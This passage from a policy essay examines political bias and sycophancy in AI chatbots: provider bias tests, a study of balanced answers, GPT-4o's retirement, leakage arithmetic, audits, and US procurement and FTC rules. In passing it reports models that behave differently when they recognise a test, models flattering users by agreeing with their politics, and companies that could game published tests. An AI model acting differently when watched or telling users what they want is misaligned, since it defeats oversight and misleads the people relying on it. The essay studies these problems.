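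The small differences between companies in Anthropic's comparison mean little. AiNews reports Anthropic's warning that the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because it tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. Graders can also disagree. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, the new grades differed most from the original ones for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic also acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias.

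A high score for even-handedness doesn't rule out sycophancy. If the landlord asks why rent control is harmful and the tenant asks why it is fair, a model that writes each an equally enthusiastic essay has treated the two sides evenly, but it has also told both people what they wanted to hear. Anthropic's separate score for acknowledging opposing views should catch some of these answers. OpenAI's results point to the same problem, because GPT-4o, which has a reputation for flattery, did better than o3 on political bias.

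Providers therefore need to test for sycophancy separately. OpenAI had no such test in its release process when it launched the April update. It has since added one and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when users in early trials like the model.

Models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In an internal check discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated a situation as a test and let this influence a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The essay objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit was broader than the political test, but a list of polished questions about abortion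 and gun control would also be easy to recognise as a test.

### Whether both sides can approve of one answer

Neither company's published political test asks people what they think of the answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, did this on a large scale. They define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of equally, and as much as possible. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' average approval scores, they first discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. From the remaining answers they choose the one with the smallest

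|s₁ − s₂|.

The first step is necessary because an answer that everybody hates would otherwise count as perfectly neutral.

The researchers chose 20 American disputes over values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and took ten questions on each from Reddit. Some were neutral and others were heavily loaded. Models from five companies answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a remark about the trade-offs. Length limits kept the answers short, and the limit for balanced answers was 150 words.

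Each of the 7,434 American participants gave their own position on four issues, then read one answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it or what instructions it had received. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table gives average approval, where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

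| Answer | People on the conservative side of the issue | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

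Each side's approval was only about 0.06 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued that side's case. Fairness ratings fell even less, by 2% at most. Grok's usual answers also treated the sides nearly equally, but people on both sides liked them less than the balanced ones, so approval depended on more than equal treatment.

Stray and colleagues treat the loss of approval as a sign of how tempted people would be to leave a balanced model for one that agrees with them. By that measure, the temptation is usually small but varies by issue. The balanced answer reduced conservatives' approval by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval by 14% on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

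The study is good evidence that a provider can give both sides the same answer without annoying most of either. It is weaker evidence about whether users would switch chatbots, because participants rated answers to other people's questions and never chose between chatbots. They said they were more willing to use an AI again if they approved of its answer, but they didn't have to act on this. Because the study excluded purely factual disputes, it doesn't support giving equal space to both sides of a question such as whether the climate is warming.

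A provider might keep users who want arguments for their own side by letting them ask for those arguments openly. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of labelled perspectives. The tenant could read the balanced answer on rent control, then click for the case in favour. She would get those arguments without switching chatbots, and the label would make it harder to mistake them for the chatbot's own view. The essay acknowledges that users might seldom click, or might find the menu a nuisance.

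### GPT-4o and its users

GPT-4o's history is the best real-world test of what happens when a provider takes an agreeable model away. OpenAI did this three times, if the April update counts as a separate model.

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Nobody had asked for it, and users and others complained that the chatbot had become too agreeable. The episode was too short to show whether people would have stopped using ChatGPT because of the flattery or because of its removal.

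In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after many paying customers asked for the old model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

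OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, and these customers weren't asking for it back. According to OpenAI (2026), they said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Neither reason concerns politics, but users can't easily tell warmth from agreement, and someone who misses a chatbot's warmth may partly miss having it agree with her.

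OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI didn't bring GPT-4o back.

The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so 0.1% could be as many as 900,000 people a day. Most of the 900 million couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, because they didn't pay. If one user in twenty had a subscription that included it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even so, about 98% of those subscribers would have been using something else on a typical day, despite their reported love for GPT-4o.

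It is unclear how many users left ChatGPT when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from it. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell below half the next month, but by then the boycott over the Pentagon deal had begun and Gemini was growing. Users devoted to GPT-4o could also leave ChatGPT and keep using the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that it stayed available through the API, so other companies could still offer it in their own apps.

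The clearest effect of the protests was on OpenAI's own products. OpenAI credits the feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Users can therefore undo part of a fix by complaining to the provider, even if none of them switch to a rival. This needn't bring back sycophancy, since in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm style alone didn't make people surer they were right.

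### How much of the benefit leaks away

The loss from users who do switch is easy to calculate. Suppose one model has 60% of all users, and it and its rivals each agree with a mistaken user 60% of the time. A fix cuts the first model's rate to 20%. If everyone stays where they are, the average rate of agreement falls from 0.60 to

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Now suppose a fifth of the model's users, or 12% of everyone, leave because of the fix. The result depends on where they go.

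| What the fixed model's users do | Average rate of agreement | Share of the benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | 0.36 | 100% |
| A fifth move to the existing rivals | 0.41 | 80% |
| A fifth move to a model that agrees 90% of the time | 0.44 | 65% |

In general, if the fix lowers a model's rate from *a*₀ to *a*₁, and a share *q* of its users move to models with a rate of *r*, the leakage is

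L = q(r − a₁) / (a₀ − a₁).

When the rivals are as agreeable as the model was before the fix, leakage equals the share of users who leave. Leakage is larger when users switch to a more agreeable model, because they end up worse off than if the provider had done nothing. With a rival that agrees 90% of the time, the fix would do more harm than good only if more than 57% of the model's users switched to it.

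The formula doesn't include the model's market share. A small provider's fix helps fewer people than a large one's, but if the same proportion of users leave, both fixes lose the same proportion of their benefit.

The case with the existing rivals looks closer to today's market. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards more sycophancy among the 54 models they compared. A mainstream company could make a model that agrees 90% of the time to attract its competitors' unhappy users, but there is little sign that any company is doing this.

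The share of users who still chose GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how many might leave. If 0.1% of users had moved to the 90% model, leakage would have been under 0.2%. If 2% had moved, it would have been 3.5%. These figures assume that everyone who still chose GPT-4o left and that nobody else did. They also treat all users alike, but the people most attached to an agreeable chatbot may be those a fix would have helped most.

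Counting people can also hide leakage, because they can move only some of their questions to another chatbot. A woman might keep using ChatGPT for work but take her quarrels with her sister to a more sympathetic app, and OpenAI would still count her as a customer. Leakage may be largest in conversations about personal matters, because people seem to want sycophancy most there. The experiments also found the most worrying effects in those conversations.

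### People who keep asking

A per-model fix does much less about someone who asks several chatbots until one agrees. Suppose she is mistaken and is willing to ask four independent models, each of which agrees with her 60% of the time. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.97.

If one provider cuts its rate to 20%, the chance becomes

1 − 0.8 × 0.4³ = 0.95.

| Models that have the fix | Chance that at least one of the four agrees |
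|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One | 95% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three | 80% |
| All four | 59% |

Fixing the first model slightly delays a user who is determined to find a chatbot that agrees with her. If she starts with the fixed model and stops when a chatbot agrees, she will ask an average of 2.2 chatbots instead of 1.6. A user who would try only one other chatbot after the fixed one gets more protection, because her chance of finding agreement falls from 84% to 68%.

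Real chatbots share many of their errors, which lowers her overall chance of finding one that agrees with her but makes fixing a single model even less useful. In the extreme case, four identical models would agree with her on the same claims, so asking all of them would get her agreement 60% of the time. If one provider fixed its model, the other three would still agree on those claims, and the figure would stay at 60%. Fixing all four in the same way would lower it to 20%.

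A user who wants agreement may not need to switch providers. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, a sentence about the user's politics was enough to reverse several models' answers. If a fix only makes a model balanced when it doesn't know the user's politics, users could easily get around it by stating them.

Fixing one model therefore protects people who stay with their chatbot but hardly affects people determined to find one that agrees with them. The evidence suggests that the first group is much larger. Most people use one chatbot app regularly, participants in the choice experiment tended to return to a model they had already picked, and extra sycophancy did not increase demand for the chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. But nobody has counted the second group, and the difference in size may be smaller on the few questions people care about most.

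### Users a fix might attract

The leakage formula assumes that a fix only drives users away. A fix could also attract users, because some would prefer an accurate adviser that tells them when they are wrong. If a tenth of the rivals' users, or 4% of everyone, moved to the fixed model and nobody left it, average agreement would fall to 0.34, compared with 0.36 if nobody switched. Leakage would be negative, because the fix would reduce agreement by about 7% more than if nobody switched.

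Stray and colleagues' ratings offer some support for this on political questions. Replacing GPT's usual answer with the balanced one raised approval by 0.08 on the conservative side and lowered it by 0.03 on the liberal side. If people chose chatbots in line with those ratings, a company with a left-leaning model might gain more users than it lost by making its answers balanced. A company whose model was already balanced would have less to gain.

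The case is harder to make for fixing sycophancy, because a user can see that an answer covers both sides but often can't see that it is more accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of newspapers implies that someone who is confident and wrong may take a frank correction as a sign of a poor chatbot, unless she soon learns the truth. A less sycophantic model should therefore attract people more easily with answers about a tax bill than about a quarrel or a moral dispute.

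Offsetting the worst kind of leakage would also take many new users. If 12% of all users left the fixed model for the one that agrees 90% of the time, the fixed model would need to gain another 21% of all users, more than half of its rivals' original users, to restore the full benefit.

A provider could find out which effect is larger by giving the less sycophantic model to a random group of users and comparing how many of them and how many other users still use the chatbot months later. OpenAI already runs small trials of this kind before a launch. In its trial of the April update, people liked the more flattering model, but the company launched it before anyone could learn whether that would last until the summer.

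## Measures that would cover several providers at once

Fixing all the main chatbots would do far more than fixing one to hinder a user who tries one after another until one agrees with her. It would also reduce leakage, because a user who disliked the change could not switch to a more agreeable mainstream chatbot. But a provider can fix its own model whenever it likes, while a common measure needs rival companies, a government or an outside organisation to decide how the models should behave.

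### Common tests and audits

In a shared test, every company's model answers the same questions under the same conditions, and someone outside the companies publishes the scores. Outsiders can do this without permission because anyone can pay to send questions to a model through its API. Researchers have done it many times, but Brookings knew of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own test. Brookings complained that the companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether a company could game the tests, or whether the two tests measure the same thing.

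It is hard to agree on how to score the answers, and two comparisons from early 2025 put the same companies in very different places. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) ranks 20 chatbot models from least to most biased. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) gives results by company from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey of Americans.

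| Company | Place in Rozado's ranking (1 = least biased) | Slant seen by the American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th, Gemini 1.5 Flash 20th | Least of eight companies, and close to neutral |
| xAI | Grok Beta 2nd | Second most left-leaning |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 17th | Most left-leaning, at four times Google's level |

The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since a small open model from Google came first in Rozado's ranking. The methods also differed. Rozado averaged four measures: how closely a model's wording resembled that of each party in Congress, the politics of its policy recommendations, its tone about 290 public figures, and its results on three political quizzes. On the first measure, a model looks more Democratic if it often writes "affordable care" and more Republican if it often writes "balanced budget". Rozado points out that the Democrats'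 phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make even a model with no political lean look left-leaning.

Asking the public avoids that problem but costs too much to repeat for every new model. Hall suggests surveying small groups from time to time and training an AI model to predict their judgements, though AI can't yet predict them accurately.

Sycophancy is easier to compare across companies because the tester doesn't have to decide which answer is neutral. Suppose a model's answers score *x*_L with liberal users and *x*_C with conservative ones, on a scale where 10 is the most liberal answer and 0 the most conservative. Then

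slant = (x_L + x_C) / 2 − c

accommodation = x_L − x_C,

where *c* is the score the tester counts as neutral. In Timoneda's abortion test, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives. A tester who takes 5 as neutral will find that it leaned left by 1.61 points, while one who takes 6.5 as neutral will find almost no lean. Both will find an accommodation of 3.58 points.

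The same approach works for quarrels, if the tester describes the same quarrel to the chatbot once from each side. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models suggests that testing sycophancy on this scale is practical. But companies could train their models on published questions, so testers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

An auditor who could see how a company trained and instructed its model would learn more than an outside tester. The New Republic (2026) describes two episodes that an audit could have uncovered. Grok's system prompt once included an instruction not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation, and Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. An outside test might have picked up odd answers without revealing the cause. An auditor could also check how much weight users' ratings carry in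 training, since the main companies don't disclose it.

Rozado wants independent organisations to monitor political bias continuously, because relying on developers alone to keep their models neutral isn't enough. These auditors would depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, unless a law or a large customer required it.

### Shared feedback and side-by-side answers

Companies could also pool their users' ratings. When Törnberg and colleagues gave two copies of a small model the same mixed audience, the difference between the copies nearly disappeared. To do this commercially, companies would have to tell their rivals what their users like, and users might object to another company receiving their conversations.

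A company could instead balance its own feedback, by giving each rating a weight of

weight = target share / actual share.

If 80% of the people rating a chatbot are Republicans and 20% are Democrats, the company can make the parties count equally by giving each Republican's rating a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each Democrat's a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. A Democrat's rating then counts four times as much as a Republican's. But the company would have to ask or guess its users' politics. Weighting would be simpler with paid raters, and Brookings recommends recruiting them from more varied political, geographic and demographic backgrounds.

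Balancing the parties can't remove an assumption that both share. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American advocacy groups, quote a warning by Rozado and Philip Tetlock that even representative raters are likely to reproduce their society's prevailing norms and biases. Balanced feedback doesn't fix sycophancy either. If Republicans and Democrats both reward flattery, giving them equal weight leaves that reward unchanged. The model might also learn to recognise each party's supporters and please them separately, as Mistral's model did in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment.

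A display that shows several models' answers together needs the least agreement among companies, and Opper already runs one. Such a display helps only people who choose to use it, and someone who wants a chatbot to agree with her can still quote the answer she likes.

A single chatbot could also show answers from several political viewpoints side by side, an option Hall considers in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. Someone would have to choose which viewpoints to show, and users might find reading several answers annoying. Companies could ask political groups to write the instructions for each viewpoint, let outside groups offer their own, or base them on well-known politicians' speeches.

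Hall's prototype uses one model, Gemini, for every viewpoint, so a factual mistake by Gemini could appear in all of them. Its neutral answers follow guidance that Hall drew from the system prompts of Claude, Grok and OpenAI's chatbot, so they reflect what a few companies consider neutral.

### The US government as a customer

The US government has tried to influence several providers at once through what it buys. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or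 can readily see them.

The order binds agencies and affects companies only through their contracts. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its model's ideological judgements, for example by showing the agency the system prompt. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

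*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance the White House budget office issued that December, sets out the details. Agencies must put the two principles into every new contract for a language model. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, before any extension at the latest. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a summary of the model, its training data or the system around it. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

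An agency may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, or details of any changes a company made to satisfy a foreign government. But it doesn't have to ask for any of these, and the guidance sets no common test or pass mark, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to check existing contracts.

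The guidance does even less about sycophancy. If the tenant says she is progressive and gets a progressive answer, the developer can argue that she prompted it. The truth-seeking principle should still prevent the chatbot from misstating how rent control affects housing, but it can't determine how the chatbot should weigh the interests of tenants against those of people looking for a home. A company could also sell agencies a neutral version and give the public a different one.

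The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, has drafted a standard clause for such contracts. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. The June version is easier on vendors because it caps the removal costs they might owe and gives them written notice and time to fix a problem before the government ends a contract, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal in August, when contractors submitted the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

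### Slant as consumer deception

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces American consumer law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would cover the chatbots the public uses. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives could be deceiving consumers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibits. It would apply to companies that market AI systems, including those that adapt another company's model.

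*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the reasoning. Companies lead people to expect that a chatbot will try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly trains it to pursue some other goal misleads them. Errors caused by the technology's limits don't count as misleading people. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. Gab could probably go on offering a conservative chatbot, since it advertises the chatbot's politics.

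The same reasoning could apply to sycophancy. A tenant who asks whether rent control reduces the number of rental homes doesn't expect a company to have trained its chatbot to please her. But the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, and sycophancy often develops without anyone intending it. The case would be stronger against a company that knew about the problem and kept advertising its chatbot as accurate.

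Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no unaltered model exists to compare a chatbot with, because turning a model that predicts text into a useful chatbot always involves choices about how it should answer. They regard those choices as protected speech, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, and warn that a future commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. But they accept that the government may be entitled to set such terms for models it buys for its own use.

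Their point about the missing baseline is most convincing on questions of value. It is weaker when a company promises one thing and tells its model to do another, because the company's own promise is then the baseline. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is pursuing only misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution doesn't protect.

### State and European rules

State officials have also used consumer law against chatbots' answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to The New Republic, the companies' chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, and Bailey suggested that this might be consumer fraud. The magazine, a critic of the Trump administration, argues that when standards are vague, companies do more than the law requires to avoid finding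 out what the standards mean.

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not to regulate political answers or flattery. But the FTC cites it as an example of a state law that could push companies to alter accurate answers, and argues that complying with state law would not excuse companies that distort answers without disclosing it. A state law against sycophancy would be less likely to conflict with this policy if it made answers more accurate.

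The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering sycophancy. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to companies that offer or use such systems in the EU. It might cover a chatbot designed to keep someone talking by encouraging a dangerous delusion, but it is very unlikely to cover one that agrees with a tenant about rent control.

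### A choice of leanings or common neutrality

It isn't obvious that all chatbots should aim for neutrality. Hall described an alternative to Harrison, in which companies offer models with different political views. Each model's slant would then matter less, because users could choose another, and no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. Hall also worries that people will choose a model that shares their values and tells them only what they already believe.

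Rozado argues for neutrality because models with different political leanings could deepen polarisation. He also doesn't want every model to share today's left-leaning slant, because that could make people's views more alike, or divide society into those who trust AI and those who see it as a tool of manipulation. He wants chatbots to be accurate about facts and to avoid taking sides on lawful moral and political views that divide the parties.

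Both the freedom Hall describes and the polarisation Rozado fears depend on people using the partisan models. The experiments suggest that some people would use them, especially if the labels were clear. But Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that supporters of both parties gave neutral answers the highest ratings. If the main chatbots stayed neutral, most people would probably keep using them.

Neutrality requires someone to separate facts from values. Rozado's rule would have a chatbot report the evidence on whether rent control reduces the number of rental homes, but take no side on whether tenants' security would justify such a reduction. If every dispute between the parties counted as a matter of values, a party could have a fact treated as an opinion just by denying it. Hall warns that people may see a correct answer as biased, and that a neutral one may subtly favour the status quo.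 Stray and colleagues let the public set the baseline, but tested their method only on disputes over values.

Even if users can choose a chatbot's leaning, someone still has to decide which position on tariffs counts as conservative, how many viewpoints to offer, and which one people get if they never choose.

Neutral models could also all be wrong in the same way. If every company trained its model to do well on the same test, the models would probably become more alike, and they already share many errors. The tenant and her landlord could then both get a balanced answer based on the same flawed housing study, and neither would learn of the flaw by asking a second chatbot. A partisan model might be more likely to criticize the study, but models with different politics don't necessarily make different mistakes. Two companies could retrain the same model in opposite political directions, and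 both versions might still give the same wrong figure for empty homes.

Most people regularly use only one chatbot, so they gain little from variety among chatbots, which strengthens the case for neutral defaults. People who do compare answers would benefit more from chatbots with different sources and training data than from chatbots with different politics. A common test could encourage variety in sources and training data by publishing separate scores for accuracy, slant and accommodation, without requiring every model to have the same slant. A conservative could then look for a chatbot that shares his values but still corrects his factual errors.

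### Models that anyone can retrain

Some developers publish their models' weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model answers. Anyone with suitable equipment can download such a model, retrain it and run it privately, and the developer can't take the copies back. Rozado cites studies in which researchers shifted a model's political leaning to the left, centre or right at relatively low cost by training it on politically skewed text. Two models made this way, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, were closer to the political extremes than any other model he tested.

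Retraining may make a model less capable. Brookings found that Arya, which Gab appears to have retrained to be conservative, sometimes garbled the answer "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". But better open models and cheaper retraining should make such faults easier to avoid.

The federal purchasing guidance doesn't require agencies to apply its rules to models they get under a free, open-source licence, though it advises them to check the models first. The FTC's policy could apply to a company that markets a retrained model deceptively, but not to someone who runs one for personal use. A published test score is also no help if the owner changes the model afterwards.

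Few people who want agreement will retrain a model themselves, since telling an ordinary chatbot their politics is much easier. But a small company or a campaign could retrain one for them and offer it as a free app that takes no technical skill to use.
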